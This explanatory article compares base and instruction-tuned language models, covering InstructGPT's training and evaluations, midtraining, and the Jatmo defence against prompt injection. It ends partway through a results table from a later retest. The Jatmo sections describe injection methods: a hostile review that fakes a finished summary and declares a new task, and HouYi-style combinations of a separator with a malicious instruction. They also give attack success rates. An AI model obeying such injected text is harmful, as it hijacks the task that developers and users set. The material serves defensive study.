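# Base (completion) language models and instruction-tuned language models: how they differ and what the difference means for security

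## How completion models and instruction-tuned models produce text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. In the first and largest stage of building one, called pretraining, developers train the network only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, also called a baseline LLM, or a completion model because it completes whatever text it receives. Most developers then train the base model further on requests paired with good responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model that answers requests. A version built for conversation is called a chat model.

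The difference matters for security because both types of model often process text written by strangers. An instruction-tuned model is trained to carry out requests, so it may also carry out a stranger's request. A base model has no training in carrying out requests or in refusing them.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary; Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the published description of a current open model, puts the figure at 262,000. The model assigns a probability to a text x of T tokens by multiplying one probability per token:

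p(x) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For a text of three tokens, this is p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂). The formula is exact by the chain rule of probability, but the network approximates each factor, the probability of a token given everything before it. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

To generate text, a program runs the network on the input, gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the input and repeats the process. It can either pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

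Suppose the whole input is "What is the capital of France?". Another question often follows a question like this in quiz sheets and exam papers. The table illustrates this pattern with invented probabilities.

| Continuation | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Another quiz question, beginning "What is" | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| A list of options: "(a) Lyon (b) Paris (c) Nice" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
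| The answer: "Paris." | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| A line of narrative: "she asked, without looking up." | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Each entry is a product of token probabilities. The 0.45 in the first row, for example, could be 0.5 for "What" right after the question mark times 0.9 for "is" after that. The base model has learned the capital of France, but it gives most of the probability to other text because other text more often comes next in documents that open this way.

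Real base models behave much like this. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that they tend to repeat the question, add more questions, give background to it, or answer it in a form people do not find helpful. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows the outputs of Ministral-3-8B Base and Ministral-3-8B Instruct side by side for one prompt, in which a worker asks for advice about feeling overwhelmed. It says the base model responded as it did because nobody had told it that it was in a conversation.

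### Getting a base model to do a task

To get an answer from a base model, a user has to write a document that the answer would naturally continue, such as the list "Italy: Rome. Spain: Madrid. Japan: Tokyo. France:". In documents with this pattern, a capital city follows each colon, so the model gives "Paris" nearly all the probability. In this technique, called few-shot prompting, the input contains a few solved examples followed by the unsolved case, and the model's parameters do not change. A zero-shot prompt contains a request but no examples. After "Paris", the base model will keep going, probably with Germany and Berlin, so the developer's program has to cut off the output.

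Researchers still use the method to compare the two types. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models can produce random values in requested proportions. Base models did not reliably follow zero-shot instructions, so the researchers gave them three question-and-answer pairs before each test question but gave the tuned model only the question. In a variant that asked for twenty values at once, one worked example removed most of the base model's apparent inability to follow the instruction. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, its lists came within 0.10 of the requested distribution on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five. The tuned model stayed within 0.10 on all five.

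Lin and colleagues put a fixed introduction and three example answers, written in the style of a polite assistant, before each of 1,000 instructions. They scored the responses for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their tuned counterparts, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. This shows that a prompt can produce much of an assistant's manner without tuning. However, these models date from 2023, and tuning now covers far more than courteous answers to single questions, so the result may not hold for current products.

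### What tuning changes

Instruction tuning, and the preference training that usually follows it, change the model's parameters but not the procedure it uses to produce text. OpenAI put GPT-3, its 2020 base model, through both stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and the tuned model still produces one token at a time from a table of probabilities. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, states that these models "continue a sequence of tokens" whether or not a developer has trained them for chat.

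An application turns a conversation into such a sequence with a chat template, a fixed format whose special tokens mark who wrote each message. Hugging Face warns that a chat model may continue the user's message if the application leaves out the tokens that open the model's reply.

The base and tuned versions of a model share their pretraining and normally have the same architecture, so researchers can subtract one set of parameters from the other. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* uses this difference, τ = θ_tuned − θ_base, to build intermediate models θ_base + ατ. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the released tuned model.

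To measure how much tuning changes a model's token choices, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer questions by greedy decoding, then checked where each token ranked in the base model's predictions at the same position. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, across 1,000 examples, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. For three matched pairs, they reported that 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the Llama average. The largest shifts were in stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", and in words of refusal and apology. They concluded that tuning mostly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

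That conclusion needs a qualification, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already written. Once an answer has begun, both models continue it, and their predictions agree. In the France example, they differ at the first token, which determines whether the output is a city or another quiz question. Lin and colleagues also found the gap widest at the start of a response. A small share of changed tokens can therefore lead to an entirely different output, so the share is a poor measure of how differently the models behave when each writes alone.

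*Nudging* (2024) ran a similar comparison on larger pairs, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that the two versions disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement after two kinds of training on mathematics and reasoning. Training on worked solutions also taught the model their surface phrasing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, made only a few changes, but these affected more than style because they occurred in places that mattered for the reasoning.

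*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined whether tuning creates a model's tendency to agree with a stated opinion or strengthens an existing one. It compared attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 on the choice of answer, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison overstates the difference because the heads were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. Across the early heads generally, the fitted slope was 1.33, which suggests that tuning more modestly strengthened a tendency the model had already learned in pretraining.

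### What this suggests about attacks

An attacker steers a base model by changing what kind of document the input appears to be. If a tuned model also continues text, but with altered probabilities, the same approach may work on it. With a tuned model, the attacker also has the option of giving it an order.

A program might use a model to summarise product reviews, one of which contains a command to do something else. If a base model is given a few-shot prompt of reviews and their summaries, the command is just part of the review, and a summary is still the most likely continuation. A tuned model is more likely to follow the command, because its training has raised the probability of text that complies with requests.

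The division between base and tuned models is probably not sharp. Pretraining text such as exercise books and email threads contains many orders followed by compliance, so a base model may comply when its input resembles that text. Developers can also train a tuned model to ignore commands that appear in the wrong place. If base models obeyed the same planted commands about as often as tuned models, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

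In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For a language model, these points include its input, its output and its training data.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model acts on it instead of on the task its developer or user set. Attackers usually do this through untrusted text, which is any part of the input that someone other than the developer or user could have written, such as a web page or an incoming email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the person typing, and a base model without refusal training has little refusal behavior to bypass.

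Extraction uses a model's outputs to recover text from its training data, which can expose private or confidential material. Poisoning happens earlier, when attackers plant examples in the training data to make the trained model behave as they want.

The standard measure for most of these is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a test's criterion for producing the result the attacker wanted. Rates from different tests are not directly comparable, because one test may count a single planted word in the output as success while another requires a complete and usable answer.

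### Telling the two types apart

A model's name is the first clue to its type, but an unreliable one. "Base" marks a base model, and "Instruct", "Chat" or "it" (short for instruction-tuned) marks a tuned one, but a name without any of these labels can refer to either. Google DeepMind's gemma-4-31B is a base model, and its tuned version is gemma-4-31B-it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese open-model developer DeepSeek, is tuned, and its base version is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Someone who assumes that both companies use the same convention will download the wrong model.

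A chat template is better evidence that a model has been instruction-tuned. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has none, which is why a study of its attention heads had to use plain-text prompts. But a template is only a formatting rule stored alongside the model, and anyone can add one to a base model.

The programming interface also helps distinguish base models from tuned ones. A completion interface accepts a single string to continue, while a chat interface accepts a list of messages, each with a role. The sample command for Gemma's base version sends "Once upon a time," to a completion endpoint. crusoeai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a page for a copy of a tuned model, has a sample command that sends the user message "What is the capital of France?" to a chat endpoint. But completion interfaces have also served tuned models, such as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

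The terms can be confusing. In reports of experiments, "baseline" often means the unmodified or undefended system that researchers compare against, whether or not it is tuned. "Base model" can likewise mean the starting point for any modification. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which lists models the company is withdrawing, includes gpt-5.4-mini, a tuned model, in a column headed "Recommended replacement base model". On Hugging Face, bartowski's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* offers compressed copies and lists DeepSeek's tuned version in the "Base model" field. Google's *Gemma (base)* seems to use the word for the core Gemma family, as distinct from its specialised variants. Readers therefore need to check whether a "base model" had training after pretraining.

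### Which types developers offer in late 2026

Base models are still easy to get as open weights, which are parameter files that anyone can download. Gemma 4 from Google DeepMind and Ministral 3 from Mistral both come in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and DeepSeek offers the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash-Base for download. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how these models work, describes base versions as useful for research and further training but usually inconvenient for chat applications. Published test scores tend to reflect this. For example, the benchmark results in Google DeepMind's description of Gemma 4 are for the tuned models.

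By contrast, access to base models through a company's own servers has shrunk. OpenAI labelled its completion interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. In January 2024 it replaced the remaining GPT-3 base models with two successors, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Microsoft lists both as retired from its Azure cloud service, with a date of 27 January 2025. OpenAI scheduled the two models to shut down on 28 September 2026 and customers' fine-tuned versions to follow on 23 October, and it recommended instruction-tuned models as replacements. By mid-November neither model appeared in OpenAI's table of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the schedule but does not confirm that they were shut down on the planned date.

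## GPT-3 and InstructGPT: one model before and after tuning

OpenAI trained its base model GPT-3 to follow instructions, named the result InstructGPT, and compared it with the original. This is an early and well-documented comparison of a model before and after tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the work, which used GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI tuned them because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

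### Three stages of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write and judge responses. For the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they wrote a good response to each of about 13,000 prompts. They also had to write most of the prompts, because customers did not often send plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

Training then raises the probability of each response given its prompt. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the standard loss for k examples as:

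loss(θ) = (1/k) ∑ᵢ −log p_θ(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

θ stands for the model's parameters. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the loss counts only the tokens of the response, so the model learns what should come after a request. OpenAI trained the model on its demonstrations 16 times. Judged by prediction error, the model began to overfit after the first pass, but people's ratings of its responses kept improving.

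The next stage produces a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter model on these pairs with the loss:

loss(θ) = −(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

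In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. The reward model, whose parameters are now θ, gives them the scores r_θ(x, y_w) and r_θ(x, y_l). σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a labeler would prefer y_w. E is the average over the labelers' comparisons, and the fraction in front keeps a prompt with nine responses from outweighing one with four.

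Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss about 1.31, so training would push the scores towards the labeler's order. When tested on labelers whose data they had not been trained on, reward models predicted their choices 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

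In the last stage, the language model writes responses to about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that it earns higher scores. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x′) ]

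The model in training is π_RL, with parameters φ, and π_SFT is a fixed copy of the model from the supervised stage. The first term, r_θ(x, y), is the reward for response y to prompt x.

The second term penalises drift from the supervised model. If training has made a response 100 times as probable as it was under π_SFT, the logarithm is about 4.6, and OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02 reduces the reward by about 0.09. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained hard to maximise its scores can produce outputs that score well but read badly. Labelers gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with β = 2.

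The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text (x′), and γ = 27.8 sets its weight. Without this term, tuning made the 175-billion-parameter model worse at several standard tests. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test scored out of 100, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt scored 69.8. The tuned model scored 52.0 without the pretraining term and 69.9 with it. On some other tests, including translation from French, the term restored less of the lost performance.

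Turning GPT-3 from a model that continues documents into one that answers requests took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining it. For the largest model, OpenAI reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining.

### What labelers preferred

When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's in 85% of direct comparisons (±3 points). To give GPT-3 the help that a base model needs, two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot introduction to put before the user's instruction. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Lin and colleagues later used prompting to bring base models much closer to tuned models, but their base models were stronger than GPT-3.

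In the best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In OpenAI's chart of this result, each model's score is how often labelers preferred its output to that of the largest model from the supervised stage. The small InstructGPT model scored higher than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the few-shot introduction.

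The test prompts came from people who were using early InstructGPT models, so they may have favored the tuned models. OpenAI repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, most of which were not phrased as instructions, and the results did not change much. A separate group of labelers who had produced no training data gave similar rankings, although they came from the same contracting firms. The result is good evidence about usefulness to customers. It is weak evidence about how much knowledge each model contains, because a base model that responds to a question with another question loses the comparison even if it could have produced the answer.

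InstructGPT also generalized beyond its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, but the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. When OpenAI asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote a story. This complicates security, because developers who train a model to follow the instructions in their training set cannot assume that it will follow only those.

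### Invented facts

Labelers checked for invented information in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the output should come from the input. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's, across the three model sizes combined.

OpenAI also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the advantage depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included six example questions and answers, an automatic grader rated 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 model as both truthful and informative, compared with 69% for the largest InstructGPT model. When OpenAI added an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the shares were 24% and 32%. InstructGPT followed that instruction and more often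 declined to give a definite answer, which made its answers less informative.

Tuning also did not make the model check what a user told it. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT treated the premise as true and generated several theories, along with a remark that no hard evidence supports them.

### Toxic output under three instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a test of offensive language, which is its most useful comparison for security. OpenAI gave each model the beginnings of 5,000 sentences from a public collection, RealToxicityPrompts, and used the Perspective API, an automatic service, to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. It ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives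 the mean scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | After supervised stage | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were equally toxic. A request for respectful language lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score to 16% below GPT-3's, which barely changed. (OpenAI's summary reports about 25% fewer toxic outputs in this condition, which may be a count of outputs over some threshold rather than a mean.) A request for offensive language raised InstructGPT's score by 0.166 and GPT-3's by 0.054, leaving InstructGPT 40% more toxic than GPT-3. At 6 billion parameters the gap was larger, 0.512 for InstructGPT against 0.261 for GPT-3, and at 1.3 billion there was almost none.

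The much stronger reaction to the offensive instruction seems to have come from reinforcement learning. After supervised training alone (the middle column), the model reacted about as little as GPT-3 did. But its toxicity scores may have been low partly because many of its outputs were very short or broken, as OpenAI suspected. Labelers also found that its continuations fitted the sentences worst. The absolute scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately included many sentences that were already toxic.

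Even so, the instruction controlled the tuned model's output in both directions and barely affected the base model's. A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better, unless its developers train it not to.

### Following requests and declining them

OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to decline anything. It told the labelers producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed this priority for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it ultimately cared about. OpenAI showed the effect with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. GPT-3 continued with more questions, and InstructGPT offered suggestions. OpenAI chose this prompt to illustrate the behavior, so the example does not show how often such answers occurred, but OpenAI also wrote that in most cases the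 models follow the user's instruction even when that could cause harm.

Tuning can therefore teach a model to follow instructions and, separately, to refuse some of them. Because developers now usually train for both, tuning can look like a single step that makes a model safer. Of the two, InstructGPT learned only to follow instructions, and in the toxicity test this gave whoever wrote the instruction more control.

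Instruction following and refusal training affect different attacks. Prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to do what its input asks. If a product review tells the model to recommend the product, training to decline harmful requests doesn't help, because the instruction is neither dangerous nor offensive. It is a problem only because a stranger wrote it, and refusal training normally concerns what a request asks for, not who made it. Refusal training matters for jailbreaks instead. InstructGPT had no refusal training, so users could often get harmful advice by asking for it directly.

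Base models can also refuse requests. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that Llama-2-7B sometimes began a mistaken refusal with words such as "I" and "Should". Tests on matched pairs of base and tuned models are needed to show how far refusals depend on tuning.

OpenAI left training models to refuse harmful requests for later work and named two difficulties. Whether an output is harmful depends on its use; for example, a company might want toxic text to train a filter against it. A model might also generalize too broadly and refuse innocent requests.

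### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, is a simpler way to do the second half of this pipeline. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses nearly the same loss as OpenAI's reward model, but replaces the score r_θ(x, y) with β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), where π is the model being trained and π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before this stage. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and β again controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

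The method can also teach a model to decline, if the preferred response in a pair is a refusal. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Bilibili did this for a small chat model, Index-1.9B-Chat. The company first tried refusals written by people. The model gave these sentences a low probability, and training it towards them made it lose other abilities and refuse too often, which suggests that OpenAI's worry about refusing innocent requests was a practical one. Bilibili then used the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, to tell the model to refuse, and took the refusals it wrote as the preferred responses. According to the report, this taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without the side effects.

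### Instruction data before instruction tuning

The base models have changed too. GPT-3 learned from a broad collection of internet text, and OpenAI added the requests and responses afterwards. Many developers now add a stage of training on selected data, called midtraining, between these two steps. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), a study of models with up to 1 billion parameters, counts instructions as one of five typical kinds of midtraining data, along with code, mathematics, general question answering and high-quality web pages.

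*OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how midtraining prepares models for reinforcement learning, calls the use of instruction data in earlier training "an increasingly common practice". Its own mixtures contain 1% instruction data to make the base model better at following instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says that including, for example, 1% instruction data considerably reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later.

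Li and colleagues at Bilibili measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They took one partly trained model and finished its pretraining in two ways that differed only in whether 7% of the data consisted of instructions. The instruction data raised the score from 43.8 to 51.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and from 12.8 to 28.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It lowered the score from 63.2 to 57.8 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The researchers note that public reports rarely state whether a base model was trained on such data. They released one base model trained with it and one trained without it, Index-1.9B-Pure. The report appeared in July 2026 but compares these models only with others from 2023 and 2024, so the models may be older than the date suggests.

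Many recent base models probably already answer questions when someone simply asks, but the evidence here is indirect. For most of its tests, Bilibili compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options. A model can rank the right option first and still respond to a question on its own by continuing with another question. The mathematics result is more direct evidence because the model had to write out a solution.

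The label "base" has become less informative for comparing the security of base and tuned models. If a base model has already seen instruction data, comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of instruction training. That data may also be part of the reason a base model follows an instruction in untrusted text, such as a comment planted in code.

### Instruction following as a side effect

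*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* examines how little training is needed to produce this behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses without the instructions they answered. They then gave the model ordinary instructions and had a language model compare its answers with those of a version trained on both the instructions and the responses. The model trained on responses alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model, with neither kind of training, won 2.4%.

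Their explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model which response fits which request. To test this, they checked how often a model gives the right response a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. The base model did so for 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned model for 77.4%. As in the France example, the base model gives other kinds of text a higher probability than the right response.

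Training on a single narrow task had a similar though weaker effect. A version of Llama-2-7B trained only on writing poems from titles won 22.9% of the comparisons, and one trained only on school mathematics won 23.7%. When the researchers asked the poetry model how the US states got their names, it explained in prose. Only training on chess games failed to produce the effect, and the chess model answered nearly everything with more chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues also got 24.4% without further training by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as the response grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

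Llama-2's pretraining may have included instruction data, which would make these results less surprising, so the researchers repeated the training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any. The results were much the same, with a 43.7% win rate for training on responses alone. The win rates come from small models from 2023 and 2024. The narrowly trained models lost most of their comparisons and were far from good assistants, but they no longer just continued text.

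Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers who adapt a model to one task test its safety as if they were releasing a general-purpose chatbot. Otherwise, a company might train a base model only to summarise reviews and assume that it cannot follow other instructions. Their experiments do not show whether such a model would follow an instruction hidden in a review, because in their tests the instruction was the whole input. The mathematics model kept to its trained format when an input closely resembled its training problems, so the review model might also keep summarising, since a review containing an instruction still looks mostly like a review.

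## Jatmo: a base model trained for one task and attacked with injected instructions

*Jatmo*, by Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a defence against prompt injection and tests it with attacks. The defence is to train a base model for only one task, such as summarising reviews, in the hope that it will ignore an instruction hidden in a review. The name is short for "jack of all trades, master of one".

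The Jatmo defence relies on the claim that a language model can follow instructions only after instruction tuning. If so, a base model trained for one task should treat an injected command as ordinary text. Almost every attack failed in the first tests. Two years later, researchers at the University of Galway tried more varied attacks on other base models, and between a tenth and a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

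### Two causes of prompt injection

Jatmo is meant for applications that use a language model to process data, not for open conversation. Such an application sends the model an input P + D. P is the developer's instruction, which is fixed in the program's source code. D is the data, which changes each time and may come from a stranger.

Piet and colleagues attribute prompt injection to two causes. First, P and D reach the model as a single string of text, so the model can confuse them. Second, instruction tuning trains the model to follow instructions in its input, so it may follow one that arrives in D.

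Databases have a similar problem when commands and data share a channel. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own query. The accepted remedy is a prepared statement, in which the program sends the query with placeholders and sends the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Piet and colleagues modeled their defense on this separation. They rejected filtering out suspicious phrases because an attacker can write the command in another language or encode it. Checking the output doesn't solve the problem either, since a false summary can look as well formed as a true one.

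### Replacing M(P + D) with F(D)

To build a Jatmo model, a developer collects example inputs Dᵢ, such as sets of product reviews. An instruction-tuned model M, called the teacher, receives the instruction P with each input and writes an output, Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ). The developer then trains a base model to produce each Rᵢ from Dᵢ alone. The loss is the same as in supervised instruction tuning, with Dᵢ in place of the instruction and Rᵢ in place of the response.

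The finished model F has only one task, so its input doesn't need P, and the application calls F(D) instead of M(P + D). The teacher is vulnerable to injection, but the developer uses it only on harmless inputs, before any attacker is involved.

Suppose P asks for a one-paragraph summary of all the customer reviews of a camera, and a competitor has written one of the reviews. In an example from Piet and colleagues, the hostile review begins with an imitation of a finished summary, followed by a statement that the task has changed and an instruction to print a single word. M receives the developer's request and the competitor's instruction in one string, with the second presented as a replacement for the first, and prints the word. A real competitor would more likely instruct the model to write that every review was negative.

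F receives only the reviews, so its input contains no instruction for the attacker to cancel. In all its training examples, a summary followed the reviews. A summary is therefore still the most likely continuation when one review contains an injected order, which is only a strange passage in that review.

Prepared statements keep commands and data apart by design, whatever the data contains. F, however, still processes D as text and continues it, so an attacker could in principle write a D that makes some other continuation more likely. How well the defence works therefore has to be tested by experiment.

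### Attacks on seven tasks

Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a tuned OpenAI model, as the teacher and OpenAI's davinci-002 as the base model. They trained a separate model for each of seven tasks, using at most 400 examples per task.

The attacks used ten general-purpose injections from HackAPrompt, a public collection from a prompt-hacking competition, and three handwritten injections for each task. The ten were those that worked best against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each injection appeared at the start of a test input, at a random point in the middle and at the end. It told the model to print a fixed text, and an attack counted as a success only if the model printed that text and nothing else. The table gives the success rate of the most effective injection at each position.

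| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo, start | GPT-3.5-Turbo, middle | GPT-3.5-Turbo, end | Jatmo model, highest rate at any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising code | 98% | 12% | 96% | 0% |
| Classifying film reviews | 100% | 89% | 99% | 0% |
| Summarising product reviews | 98% | 93% | 100% | 2% |
| Translating English to French | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| Summarising news | 99% | 71% | 100% | 1% |
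| Detecting toxic comments | 89% | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Rating sentence similarity | 99% | – | 100% | 0% |

The best injections succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo 97% of the time when placed at the start or end of the input and 67% of the time when placed in the middle, for an average of 87%. Piet and colleagues report that the best attacks on the Jatmo models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. The rates in their table for these models average about 0.15%.

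The Jatmo paper also reports that only two of 23,400 injected inputs succeeded, which is less than 0.01%. This rate is lower than the others because it counts all 13 injections for a task, including those that never worked, while the others count only the best injection for each task and position. Both successes came from product reviews, with the same injection at the end of the input. Each task had about 100 test inputs, so these two successes make up the 2% in the table. The figure of under 0.5% is the fair comparison with 87%, since both describe the best attacks.

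The total of 23,400 injected inputs equals 3,900 for each of six tasks, but the final study has seven. The first version of *Jatmo* had six, so the number probably dates from then. The 1% for news summaries also suggests a third success that the researchers don't mention. Neither discrepancy changes the result much.

The strict definition of success could have missed partial successes, so Piet and colleagues read the 3,900 outputs for news summarisation and found four. In two, the model printed the attacker's word and then wrote the summary, and in the other two it produced nonsense that included the word.

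A more serious weakness is the choice of attacks. The ten HackAPrompt injections were the ones that worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model that follows instructions. An attacker who knew that the target had started as a base model might write text that made the input look like a different kind of document, instead of giving an instruction. The injection that succeeded may have had this effect because it was much longer than the rest of the input, and a few short reviews followed by a long block of other text don't look much like a set of reviews.

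The experiment also changed several things at once. Unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo, a Jatmo model started from a base model, was trained on a single task and received no instruction in its input. Piet and colleagues expected that the same training would not protect a model that was already instruction-tuned, but they did not test this.

### The price of a single-task model

All seven models came within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality, measured by accuracy on the classification and similarity tasks and by ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo on the others. Those ratings may be too high, because the models were trained to imitate GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs.

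The amount of data needed depends on the task, with ten examples enough for product reviews and 100 for news. A developer with no data can have GPT-4 generate the inputs. When GPT-4 had one real example as a guide, models trained on up to 800 generated inputs reached 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality. Without a real example, the generated news articles differed too much from real ones, and the summaries were worse. The translation model became unstable when it sampled tokens from its full probability distribution. Piet and colleagues suspected it was switching between its new task and ordinary text completion.

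Jatmo's main drawback is that every instruction needs its own model. A company that summarises reviews, translates them and checks them for abuse has to train three models, and has to train again if it wants its summaries written differently. *DataSentinel* (2025), which proposes a way to detect injections, calls this computationally inefficient. Needing a model for each instruction also rules out open-ended chat, where a user may type each instruction only once. Running the model costs nothing extra, though, and a small model trained for one task may be cheaper to run than a large general one.

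Base models have also become harder to get. Piet and colleagues urged companies to keep offering them for customers to fine-tune. OpenAI is withdrawing davinci-002, so a developer who wants to use this defence today would probably start from an open-weights model.

Jatmo also does not stop an attacker from lying. Instead of hiding an instruction in a review, the competitor can write that the camera broke after a day, or post ten such reviews, and F will faithfully summarise them. Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all of D, and they exclude attacks that only spoil the output, because someone with that much control could delete the data. The defence protects the choice of task, but the truth of the summary still depends on who wrote the reviews.

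### The Galway retest

In April 2025, *DataSentinel* still described Jatmo models as "not vulnerable to prompt injection". That December, Suri and McCrae (2025) ran a harder test of this claim in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They trained three open base models to summarise Amazon beauty reviews in groups of three, using 1,500 examples with summaries written by GPT-3.5. They also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same training, a comparison missing from the original Jatmo experiment.

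Their attacks came from HouYi, a program that builds each injection from a normal task, a separator and a malicious instruction, then recombines and alters these parts to find versions that work. The original program used OpenAI's models to rewrite and score the attacks. Suri and McCrae instead used ChatGPT to prepare many wordings of each malicious instruction and systematically combined them with different separators and tasks.

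The attacks used two types of injected instruction, one to add a particular word to the end of the output and one to reveal the current date. Each model received 72 prompts of each type. The last column of the table gives the ROUGE-L score, which measures the overlap in wording between the model's summaries and the reference summaries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Added the word | Gave a date | Average | ROUGE-L |
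|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, from base | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% | 0.29 |
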